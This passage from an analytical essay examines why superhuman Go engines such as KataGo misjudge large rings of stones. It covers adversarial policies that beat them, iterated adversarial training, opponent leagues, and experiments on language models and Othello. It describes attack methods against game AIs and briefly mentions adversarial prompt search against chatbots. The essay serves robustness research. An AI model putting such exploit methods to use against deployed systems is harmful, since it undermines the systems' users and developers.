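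Distance looks like a poor explanation for the transformer's errors. The model misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards, and its layers can connect any two parts of the board directly.

The transformer's loss to Li is a small piece of evidence, from only one game, that the cause is in the training. Li opened with the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner pattern that earlier engines were known to misplay. KataGo had trained on hand-placed positions to fix this, but the transformer had not, and it fell behind early. In the second game Li agreed to avoid the pattern, and the transformer won. The new engine seems to have acquired another of the old engines' weaknesses despite its different structure.

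### A network that combines the two

Structure can still make a large difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compares two networks for the full-sized board, one with ten convolutional blocks and the other with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks spaced among them. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players, so differences in data cannot explain why one did better.

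The researchers took 24 games in which the original adversary had drawn KataGo into building a ring, and tested whether each network could predict who would end up owning the stones in the ring. They then had each network play the adversary 30 times from a position in each game where the ring was already on the board. They also tested the networks on 166,500 ladders from human games.

| Test | Convolutional | Hybrid |
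|---|---|---|
| Adversary's success rate from ring positions | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Average squared error in judging the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The network gives each point a number from −1, for certain White ownership, to 1, for certain Black ownership. A certain but wrong answer is off by 2, so its squared error is 4, while answering 0 every time gives a squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error score of 2.58 therefore means that it was often confidently wrong. The hybrid's 1.07 is a big improvement, but it is no better on average than answering 0 and a long way from what a competent human would manage. That average could come from correct answers on most rings and confident mistakes on a few.

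The ladder test measured what the networks had already learned. Ju and colleagues froze each network, added a small output for predicting whether the chased stones would escape, and trained only that output. The hybrid's better score means its internal calculations held more usable information about ladders, as expected if transformer blocks help connect distant parts of the board.

The ring results come from a fairly easy test, because nobody retrained the adversary against the hybrid. A retrained adversary might do much better, as with KataGo's seeded networks.

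A pure transformer may not be a good test of the structural explanation. On the 9×9 board, Ju and colleagues trained several designs by self-play and matched them against four small KataGo networks. A pure transformer won 39.85% of its games, a pure convolutional network won 54.6%, and the best hybrid won 60.8%. The hybrid had fewer adjustable weights than the convolutional network, so its advantage did not come from size. The researchers think convolution is important for recognising local patterns. An engine without it might therefore misjudge rings for a different reason than a convolutional engine does.

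### A cheap rule for both kinds of network

The transformer engine also learned from self-play, so its failure fits an explanation that combines training data with network structure. Both kinds of network may have learned a simple rule that is wrong for rings, and their training games may have contained too few rings to correct it.

A transformer can compare two distant stones directly, but it still has to trace the links between them to determine whether they belong to the same group. To judge a race, it also has to count each liberty only once. In principle it could trace the links in a few layers, by connecting each stone to its neighbours, then to stones two links away, then four, then eight. But a rule that adds up the liberties of nearby stones of the same colour would be simpler and would nearly always give the right answer. Nobody has shown that Tseng and colleagues' engine uses such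 a rule, but this would explain why removing convolution did not remove the blind spot.

If this is right, a network's structure affects how many rings it must train on before it can judge them. KataGo's improvement with seeded positions fits this, as does the hybrid's advantage over a convolutional network trained on the same games. "Narrow data" and "the wrong kind of network" would then not really be competing explanations.

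KataGo's own transformers may eventually provide more evidence. When KataGo's developers released these networks in July 2026, they described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They added transformers to the main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play over to them. By 15 September they had found that training problems were probably holding the transformers back, and were looking for a fix. The developers didn't mention cyclic groups in these announcements, and no one seems to have published a test of whether the new networks still misjudge them.

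If KataGo's transformers judge rings well, the reason could be seeded training games rather than the networks' structure. The developers released the first transformers before the main run used any for self-play, so these transformers presumably learned from the games of KataGo's convolutional networks, including games that started from seeded rings. A cleaner experiment would train a convolutional network, a transformer and a hybrid by self-play without any seeded rings, bring them to about the same strength, and then train an adversary against each with the same amount of compute.

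## The case that training without an adversary causes them

Scarce data and the structure of the network could each explain why KataGo misjudges rings. A third explanation is that no adversary searched for its mistakes during training. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu calls strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". On this view, we should expect this gap from the way people train neural networks.

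Ordinary training reduces the average penalty for a system's answers, with each input weighted by how often it turns up in training. An attacker chooses the input, so only the largest penalty on any single input matters. If a system fails on one input in a million, ordinary users will hardly ever see the failure, but someone who knows the input can cause it every time.

Broad pretraining changes p(x) by spreading the data over more kinds of input, but it still minimises the average penalty. If training without an adversary causes blind spots, language models should have them too, and more text will not reliably remove them. An adversary would help by continually producing inputs with a high penalty, which keeps them common in training for as long as the system fails on them.

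This explanation overlaps with the one from data, since an adversary also changes the data. The two differ on whether the important change is more variety or a search aimed at the system's own errors.

### Why self-play isn't a search for mistakes

Each side in self-play is trying to beat the other, so self-play might seem to include an adversary already. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can do better than break even on average if the players take each side equally often.

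Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define a strategy's exploitability as the average score its worst possible opponent, called a best response, gets against it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the exploitability is 1 for always playing rock and 0 for choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability.

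In fictitious play, an idealised method, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first strategy is rock, the next is paper. Once paper makes up enough of the average, scissors becomes the best response, and the average gradually approaches a third of each. A learner that trains only against its latest version can instead cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, which DeepMind (2019) describes as an agent "chasing its tail".

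KataGo's training does not meet the conditions of the proof. Fictitious play requires an exact best response at every step, and finding even a rough best response to KataGo took a lot of compute. KataGo's self-play only has to produce a network that does a little better against a copy of itself, and the copy has the same blind spot.

Self-play removes some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues expect it to have already found most exploits that are easy to discover. The remaining exploits should be ones that require a long plan and bring no reward until the end, and the cyclic attack fits that description well.

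"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" cites earlier research suggesting that rock-paper-scissors cycles fade in games like Go as the players get stronger. Its own result is a counterexample, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and most amateurs beat the adversary.

The problem extends beyond KataGo. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained a program to approximate a best response and used it to exploit an AlphaZero agent. According to Wang and colleagues, the program in a later version of that work won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it at 800 visits. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier simulated robotics game in which one player tries to get past the other, and adversaries learned to fall over and curl into a ball.

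### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If KataGo's training lacked an adversary, the obvious remedy is to add one. Tseng and colleagues started with the KataGo network from the original attack and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. They trained the engine further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They stopped when its win rate levelled off.
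2. They trained the adversary further against the improved engine, until it won most games or used up its compute budget.

At 256 visits, the engine soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the older ones. But it seldom reached 100%, which is a poor result against opponents that lose to amateurs.

Tseng and colleagues then tested the final engine against the ninth adversary and two others that had played no part in the nine rounds:

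| Adversary | Compute, as a share of the engine's | Engine's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| "Atari" | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| "Atari" | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| "Stall" | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| "Stall" | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

All three adversaries use rings. The atari adversary is the most striking case, because Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. It could have found any weakness in the engine, but it found rings again, even though the engine had been through nine rounds of training against them.

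The results page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how the attacks differ. The atari adversary gets the engine to link its stones with bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. The link is normally very secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points, the player can take the other. In a sample game, the adversary threatens to cut two joints. The engine connects each time, which uses up one of the ring's liberties, and the adversary soon captures everything. The ninth adversary builds a small diamond of four stones and lets the engine surround it. The stall adversary begins by passing several times, and nobody fully understands why.

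These are small variations to a human, and Tseng and colleagues say they are all about equally easy to defend against. The engine had learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning what they had in common.

After the nine rounds of training, more compute was still needed to beat the engine when it had time to search. The two new adversaries almost never won at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten the original KataGo in 97% of games. The ninth adversary did much better, but it inherited the training of all its predecessors, which came to 7,337 GPU-days.

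Adversarial training also made the engine a worse Go player. With both at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the final engine in 66% of games. An engine that spends 18% of its training games on bizarre opponents gets less practice at normal Go, which is one reason a developer might not want to train that way.

Nine rounds may not have been enough, or the adversaries may have been too similar. Each adversary started from the one before, so the engine trained against one family of attacks rather than nine independent ones. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think an engine might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, and they suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less compute.

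### New attacks on the seeded networks

Retrained adversaries also beat the KataGo networks that had trained on seeded rings. When search increased from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, the cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27%. Against the May 2024 network, which had trained on seeds from the latest attacks, a different cyclic adversary's win rate fell only from 75% to 56%.

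The gift attack, which uses no ring, is more informative about what the seeds missed. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the team's results pages, goes through a game in which KataGo puts its winning chances at 98% by move 24:

- At move 206 KataGo offers the adversary two stones for no reason. The gift does no harm there, and KataGo repeats it several times over the following moves.
- After move 263 the adversary has one eye at the top of the board, in a group that should still die. Another gift there would now save the group.
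- KataGo makes the gift at move 344, and the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. The adversary then makes a second eye.
- The same thing happens on the left side at move 366, and KataGo loses the game.

KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The input presumably helps little because it describes the current position, while the problem arises a few moves later. But the gift would gain nothing even without the rule, so it is hard to see as a reasonable habit that fails in one unusual case.

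Pelrine tried to copy these attacks by hand. The gift attack worked against the December 2023 network at one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The first cyclic attack on that network took more than 20 attempts before it worked at 512 visits. Pelrine finally succeeded by disguising the last threat to the ring as an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere. The larger ring that had beaten the May 2024 network was much easier to use. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with it at 4,096 visits after two failures.

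### What this means for the explanation from data

The results of the nine rounds fit poorly with the simplest version of the data explanation, which is that KataGo misjudged rings because they were too rare to be worth learning about. Games against the adversary made up 18% of games, about 225 times the share that KataGo first started from seeded rings. Rings were therefore no longer rare, and KataGo had a strong incentive to learn the correct rule. Instead, it seems to have learned a set of corrections for particular shapes.

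A defender of the data explanation can reply that the training data still lacked the new variants. But this reply implies that a network needs examples quite close to each variant to handle it correctly, so broader data helps only if it happens to include those examples. This weakens the prediction about language models, because a very large body of text can cover thousands of subjects and still contain nothing close to the input that an attacker will choose.

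This also weakens the missing-adversary explanation. If a lack of opposition were the whole cause, nine rounds of training against an adversary should have done more than move the weakness to a slightly different ring. Both explanations seem to depend on how far the network generalises from each example. An adversary, like a broader dataset, supplies examples, and these networks learn much less from them than people do.

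### Larger pools of opponents

Perhaps a single adversary is too narrow, and the engine needs many opponents with different ideas. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, is the best-known attempt at this. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of nearly 900 players that grew over 44 days of training. It had three kinds of member:

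- **Main agents** are the players that the developers want to make strong. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league.
- **Main exploiters** train against the main agents alone, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat everyone in the league, which the paper calls "global blind spots".

The choice of opponents matters as much as their number. If a main agent played all 900 opponents equally often, it could lose every game to one exploiter and its average win rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. A drop that small would provide little training signal to correct the weakness, even though the pool contains an adversary.

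AlphaStar's developers dealt with this by giving each past opponent a weight of (1 − x)^k, where x is the agent's chance of beating it and k is a number they choose. If k is 2, an opponent the agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, while one it beats 30% of the time has a weight of 0.49, so the agent meets the second opponent 49 times as often until it learns to win.

There are signs that this worked. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents did better against test opponents from outside the league. Vinyals and colleagues also measured the exploiters' contribution in a simplified version of the training. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' playing-strength rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The same additions made the whole league harder to exploit, raising its score on a relative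 measure from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher whom Garisto (2019) interviewed, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

A more general method is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It keeps a growing set of strategies, works out how to mix them, trains a new strategy to beat the mixture, and adds that strategy to the set. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover something like the cyclic attack by itself and remove the vulnerability through training. No one seems to have published an attempt to use PSRO with a Go engine of KataGo's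 strength.

### Methods that aim for an equilibrium

Another approach is to change the learning rule so that self-play settles on a strategy instead of cycling between strategies. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a Stratego program trained this way. Stratego is a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, so a good player has to bluff and be unpredictable.

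DeepNash's training adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. The penalty damps the cycles, and learning settles at a fixed point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Perolat and colleagues show that an exact version of this procedure converges to an equilibrium. DeepNash approximates the procedure with a neural network, and it won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert humans.

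Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as robust to opponents that try to exploit it. That claim rests mainly on theory, because they also say that computing a best response during training is intractable in Stratego. Wang and colleagues' result is a good reason to be careful about the claim, since idealized self-play also has a convergence proof.

A later Stratego program, Ataraxos, had a somewhat better test. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) matched it against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever. They spread 20 games over three weeks, told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, and paid him a bonus for each win or draw. This gave him time and a financial reason to look for a blind spot, but he won only one game and drew four. Still, 20 games are a small search, given that people used KataGo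 for about three years without finding the cyclic attack. Training an adversary against Ataraxos would test it far more thoroughly.

Rudolph and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using games small enough for a computer to find the best response exactly. These included versions of noughts and crosses and of 3×3 Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. Across 7,000 training runs, DeepNash's algorithm, PSRO and a form of fictitious play all failed to outperform ordinary self-play with well-chosen settings. The researchers warn that they tried only one version of each method, with a limited amount of training.

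Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a much larger game only against its current self, without a league or human data. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These results count against the idea that an elaborate pool of opponents is always necessary, but I would not conclude much from them about rings. In games with hidden information, the usual danger is that training cycles through strategies that beat one another, and a suitable learning rule can prevent that. The difficulty in Go is finding a plan that takes dozens of moves to work. No such plan exists on a 3×3 board, and a human opponent in Generals.io may not find one.

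### Language models after pretraining

The contrast between self-play and broad pretraining is clearest for a base model, because some later stages of training closely resemble KataGo's.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model writes several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The model's own behaviour determines which solutions it learns from. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem and would use a certain method once in 10,000 attempts, that method appears for about one problem in 600. Training keeps reinforcing the methods that already work, so the unusual one may become even rarer.

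The checker also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a sound method if the shortcut gives the right answer to every problem in the training set. KataGo's rule for counting liberties persisted through training in much the same way.

So there is some reason to expect this kind of training to narrow a model's behaviour. But the model starts from habits it learned from a huge variety of text, whereas KataGo started from random play. Developers also often penalise a model for drifting too far from how it behaved before this training. AlphaStar's developers used the same kind of penalty to keep their agents close to human play, because they thought agents exploring at random would almost never discover some of the game's strategies. Narrower behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean more blind spots. A model that always solves equations the same way varies less but may make fewer mistakes.

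Some developers use self-play more directly, for instance by having one copy of a model set problems for another. The first copy can act as an adversary of sorts if it is rewarded when the second fails. The checker can correct an error that both copies share, but only if one of them proposes a problem that reveals it. In Go, the final score is a perfectly reliable checker, but it did not help KataGo with rings of stones because neither side tried to capture them.

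Adversarial testing comes closest to supplying what is missing under the third explanation, which is training against an adversary. Developers use people and programs to find prompts that make a language model misbehave, including short strings that work on many prompts, and then train the model on what they find. Tseng and colleagues did roughly the same in Go for nine rounds. Go should have been the easier case, since a player has only a few hundred legal moves and the rules decide who won. Developers who test language models also often look for harmful answers rather than simple mistakes that a competent person would avoid, so they may miss many blind spots.

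The two kinds of system are therefore less different than they first appear. A modern chatbot's training combines broad pretraining with data the chatbot generated itself and examples from people trying to break it. Since December 2022, KataGo's training has combined self-play with positions that came from attacks. One could test whether broad pretraining causes a chatbot's failure by giving the same inputs to its base model. If only the finished model fails, a later stage of training probably introduced the fault. But the results can be hard to interpret, because a base model continues text instead of following instructions, and may get a question wrong only because its continuation isn't an attempt at an answer.

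## Would human game records have filled the gap?

If KataGo misjudges rings because self-play left them out, human games might supply them. People have recorded millions of Go games, and AlphaGo learned from such records before it beat Lee Sedol. If missing data is the problem and human games can fill the gap, those games should contain a useful number of dangerous rings, and networks that learned from them should judge rings better.

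### How often people build large rings

Wu based the estimate of under 0.1% of games on human play. Wu says a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional tournaments and leagues, and is usually news among Go commentators. In the post that luigi quotes, Wu adds that natural examples were too rare in professional games to train on. The attack made it much easier to generate examples for KataGo's seeded games.

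"Every few years" suggests that notable rings appear in well under 0.1% of games. Suppose top professionals play 3,000 recorded games a year and a notable ring appears every three years. That is one game in 9,000. If other players build rings equally often, a collection of 5 million games would contain only about 550 such games.

The records may also leave out the most useful part, the capture itself. A strong player who sees the danger will usually save the ring, and one who sees it too late will often resign before the opponent captures it. Weaker amateurs probably lose more rings, so their games might be a better source, but nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

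This weakens one version of the argument that narrow data explains the blind spot. Rings seem to be rare in games between good players, whether people or programs, so the gap isn't peculiar to self-play. Human games differ from self-play in many ways, but they don't seem to contain many more rings. Training KataGo on toroidal Go, a suggestion luigi passes on, would address the gap more directly, because opposite edges of the board join up in that variant and these shapes are more common.

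### Networks that learned from human games

The best direct evidence comes from Ju and colleagues' convolutional and hybrid networks, which learned only from human games. Neither network evaluated rings well, so a million games between strong players did not fill the gap.

This result is limited evidence because both networks were much smaller than the KataGo network in the original attack. Ju and colleagues also did not test same-sized networks trained on a million self-play games, so human games might help somewhat but not enough to fill the gap.

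KataGo's human-style networks would allow another test, but no one seems to have published results for them on cyclic groups. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as networks trained on human game records to imitate players at 27 levels, from beginners to professionals. The beginner version chose one of KataGo's own candidate moves in 67.4% of 1,000 test positions, and the strongest version did so in 87.8%.

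The test would be fairly simple:

1. Take positions from the attack in which one move would still save the ring, and make a copy of each with the loop broken, as Wu did.
2. Find the move that the human-style network rates most highly in each position. The settings for strong players matter most, because beginners might miss the danger too.
3. Do the same with a KataGo network of about the same size from before December 2022, when seeding began.

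If the human-style network handled both versions and the older KataGo network failed only when the loop was intact, human games would seem to fix the blind spot. If both networks failed on intact loops, the argument that narrow self-play data causes the blind spot would be much weaker.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

In an older example, AlphaGo, an engine that had learned from people, made a serious mistake in its only loss to Lee Sedol, in March 2016. It had won the first three games of the match. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that Lee's move 78 in the fourth game impressed the commentators and disrupted AlphaGo's play. According to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, first said that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 87, then corrected this to move 79, explaining that the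 program had not detected the mistake until later.

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, discussed the loss in a talk that June. The forum user wineandgolover reported in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* that the latest version found the right reply to Lee's move. Another user in the thread copied out Huang's slide, which listed two possible causes. The right reply may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have been weak because its training set had too few similar positions. The same user had the impression that DeepMind had fixed the problem mostly by training for longer.

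Huang's second suggestion applies the argument from data to a program that had studied human games, but those games trained only part of it. According to the summary of the talk, AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on a public server, and then improved through self-play. The value network, where Huang suspected the weakness, learned from 30 million games of self-play. The loss is therefore little evidence of whether human games would have made AlphaGo better at judging who was winning.

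The mistake also may not have been a blind spot. Move 78 surprised experts, so a competent human might well have failed to answer it.

DeepMind drew nearly the opposite lesson about human data. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, used "delusions" for positions that AlphaGo persistently misjudged. In AI Podcast Clips' *AlphaZero and Self Play (David Silver, DeepMind)*, Silver says these errors came partly from starting with human data, and partly from the search and the learning algorithm. More reinforcement learning fixed them. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says that the team collected 100 such positions and that AlphaZero, which used no human games, eventually judged all of them correctly. When the team retrained AlphaZero from new random weights, it corrected the same errors in roughly the same order.

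That is good evidence that self-play can repair many errors without human help, but weaker evidence that human data caused those errors, because AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways too. A list of known errors also omits undiscovered ones, and KataGo, which uses much the same method as AlphaZero, had the blind spot for rings.

According to Silver, a program corrects itself when it rates a position as winning and then loses, which may never happen with a large ring if both players rate the ring as safe. Silver accepts that fixing one error can lead to another, but points out that self-improvement must eventually reach perfect play if the program can store every state of the game in a table. No Go program can store that many states, so Go programs have to generalise, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

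### FineArt and Golaxy

Two Chinese engines, Golaxy and Tencent's FineArt, might provide a better test, since both misjudge cyclic positions and at least one probably started from human games. In the discussion where Wu described testing other engines, the team behind the attack pointed to a video in which both engines make much the same mistake as KataGo. The team noted that this did not prove anyone could steer either engine into such a position from the start of a game. The team's later results page, *Vision transformer*, lists both among the engines that cyclic attacks beat.

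It is less clear what these engines learned from. The technology news site Synced (2017) interviewed FineArt's team leader after the engine won a computer tournament in Tokyo in March 2017. The win came seven months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero and showed that an engine could reach the top without human games, so FineArt probably used some human games at that stage. But according to the headline, its strength came from new reinforcement learning techniques, and Tencent could have retrained it from scratch before anyone tried the cyclic attack.

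It is less clear whether Golaxy learned from human games. It appeared in 2018, after AlphaGo Zero, but *Interview with Golaxy developer Dr. Jinxing* (posted by 0714952377, 2019) traces it to an earlier program from Tsinghua University. The two engines' failures are therefore what one would expect if human games don't help, but they can't prove it. Even if both engines began with human records, long self-play afterwards could have replaced much of what they had learned.

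### What an explanation might add

More games may add the wrong kind of breadth. People learn Go from books, teachers and arguments about mistakes as well as from positions. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that people can also misjudge the two-headed dragon at first, and some ask why a group that looks dead is still alive. But they usually pick up the idea fairly quickly once someone explains it.

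A verbal rule can cover cases that the learner has never seen. "A string comes off the board when it has no liberties" applies to a ring like any other shape, and a beginner can learn it in a minute. KataGo's network has to infer how groups live and die from positions and results, and a rule that double-counts liberties around a ring fits nearly all of that data. If this is the important difference, broad pretraining could help a language model because the text contains the rule, even if it contains hardly any examples of rings.

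However, verbal explanation can't account for all of the human advantage, because Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from Wang and colleagues' game records. Pelrine already understood liberties and races, and may only have needed to notice that the engine didn't understand them. A learner may pick up such concepts quickly from words, but still has to apply them to the board.

### Language models that play Go

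Language models can learn from both written commentary and board positions, but the results so far are mixed. Ma and colleagues trained LoGos, a language model that discusses a position before choosing a move. They took more than 10 million positions from 5 million games by professionals and top amateurs. KataGo supplied the best moves, likely continuations and winning chances for each position, and a template turned these into text. They added 100,000 human comments on positions, along with worked reasoning in mathematics and programming. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on KataGo's evaluations.

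On the same 1,000-position test, the larger version of LoGos scored 88.6%, slightly above the strongest human-style network. The best general language model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3%. When the researchers skipped the first training stage and used only reinforcement learning, their models never reached the beginner network's 67.4%. General text had evidently taught these models little about choosing moves.

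LoGos is not a clean test of human data, though, because its training positions came from people but were judged by KataGo. If KataGo misjudged a cyclic group in the training set, LoGos would have learned the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested LoGos on cyclic groups, which would at least show whether it inherited KataGo's blind spot.

LoGos's words also may not guide its moves. Top amateur players reviewed 226 of its answers and judged 96.5% of the moves correct, but only about 55% of the explanations. In 37 cases, the right move came with a wrong explanation. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) examined this more closely in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*. They trained LoGos further on Go terms and commentary, then tested whether it could recognise atari, a move that leaves an enemy group with one liberty.

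Chen and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of a single stone. A certain move gave atari in one position but not in the other, where the group had an extra liberty. The model got both right in only 14.6% of pairs and answered "atari" both times in 58.1%. It seems to have learned what atari usually looks like without reliably checking the liberties, which is close to Wu's account of KataGo and rings.

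Its accuracy also fell as the threatened group got larger:

| Stones in the threatened group | Positions | Atari recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 912 | 69.8% |
| 3 | 322 | 64.9% |
| 4 | 109 | 63.3% |
| 5 or more | 119 | 58.0% |

Rings are much larger than most of these groups, so a model like this would probably struggle with them. But it might struggle just as much with a long group that has no loop, which would suggest a general weakness at reading the board rather than a blind spot like KataGo's. The experiment also covers only one small model, with 7 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a version not trained on terminology.

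General language models have the same difficulty in a milder form. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, gave several of them 600 life-and-death problems, in which a player must find the move that saves or kills a group. The models either chose among four moves or had to find one for themselves:

| System | Easy: four choices | Easy: open | Hard: four choices | Hard: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
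| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 27.8% | 34% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| KataGo, 200 visits | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

Guessing among four moves would score 25%, so both language models did only a little better than chance on the hard problems. Gemini's score on the easy open problems is more impressive and is higher than KataGo's. LoGos often played elsewhere on the board instead of solving the problem.

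These problems don't test large rings either. Bai and colleagues kept only problems whose relevant stones fit in a limited region, which would exclude most of the rings in the attack. They also found that the models lost track of coordinates and stone positions. LoGos had a similar difficulty. Its accuracy fell as the list of moves grew longer, until Ma and colleagues also supplied the current board as a grid.

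A good test of language models on rings would therefore supply the board as a grid and include copies with the loop broken. Some trials would include no help, some a few solved examples, and others a explanation in words of why a ring can die. If the explanation helped most, that would support the idea that language adds something that more positions do not. The test would also need to ask about particular boards, because papers and forum posts have described the cyclic attack since 2022, and a recent model could explain it well but still fail to recognize it on a board.

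The results might also depend on whether the model could run code. Chen and colleagues suggest combining language models with explicit calculations about the board. A model that could write and run a short program to count liberties might get the right count for a ring-shaped group even if it had never seen one in a game.

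## Experiments that vary how widely the training games range

Go engines differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their training games. That effect is easier to test in small models that learn from written game records, because researchers can keep the network and training method fixed and change only the games. Most of these models train as language models do, by predicting the next move from the moves so far, without the board position as input.

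"Broad" training data could mean more games, more human variety, or wider coverage of legal positions in these tests. Human variety comes from having many players with different skills and ideas. Coverage is how many of the positions allowed by the rules appear in the games, including ones no sensible player would choose. Data can be broad in one of these senses but not another. Ten million games of random legal moves cover many strange positions without any human variety. Broad pretraining supplies an enormous amount of text and plenty of human variety, but not necessarily good coverage.

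### Random and championship games in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to track the discs' colours to know which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small transformers on lists of Othello moves without telling them the rules or the board's layout. One model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 human championship games. On new games, the random-game model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained one.

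The random-game model had not just memorised its games. Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million random games that never used one of the four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. But some positions from the excluded games can also arise through other move orders, so less than a quarter of possible positions were excluded.

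This looks like good evidence for coverage, since championship players avoid most legal moves. But the random-game model also had nearly 180 times as many games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, varied the amount separately, and these are the error rates for one small transformer, GPT-2, trained from scratch:

| Training games | Championship games | Random games |
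|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | not available | 13.6% |
| 2 million | not available | 10.4% |
| Full set | 5.6% | under 0.1% |

With 20,000 games of each kind, the model trained on championship games made fewer errors than the one trained on random games. Even 2 million random games produced a higher error rate than the full championship set of roughly 130,000. Random games produced a lower error rate only with the full set of about 24 million. Li and colleagues' result therefore supports the amount of training data as an explanation at least as much as it supports coverage.

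However, each of these models was tested on new games of the kind it had trained on, and human games resemble one another more than random games do. Coverage should matter most when the test games differ in kind from the training games. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) used random legal games to test a model trained on strategic human Othello games. After 15 random moves, the model chose a legal 16th move only 88% of the time.

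The random-game model has weaknesses too. Its 0.01% error rate counts only its top choice. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports the total probability that the model gave to all illegal moves. This total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% near the end, where a program that drew moves according to these probabilities would play an illegal one about one time in 14.

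### Detours in Othello and Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave Li and colleagues' two models a stricter test. They took pairs of openings that led to the same board and so had the same legal continuations. They sampled up to 30 continuations after one opening, using only moves the model gave at least a 1% chance, and checked whether the model also allowed them after the other. One mismatch counted as a failure. The random-game model passed 98% of the time, and the championship model almost never passed.

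A championship model might fail this test because it gives bad but legal moves less than a 1% chance. The boards also came from simulated random games, which favours the model that trained on such games. Another of Vafa and colleagues' tests avoids the first problem. They let each model play out a game using its top choices, but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. The table shows how many games then stayed legal throughout:

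| Chance of replacing each move | Championship model | Random-game model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

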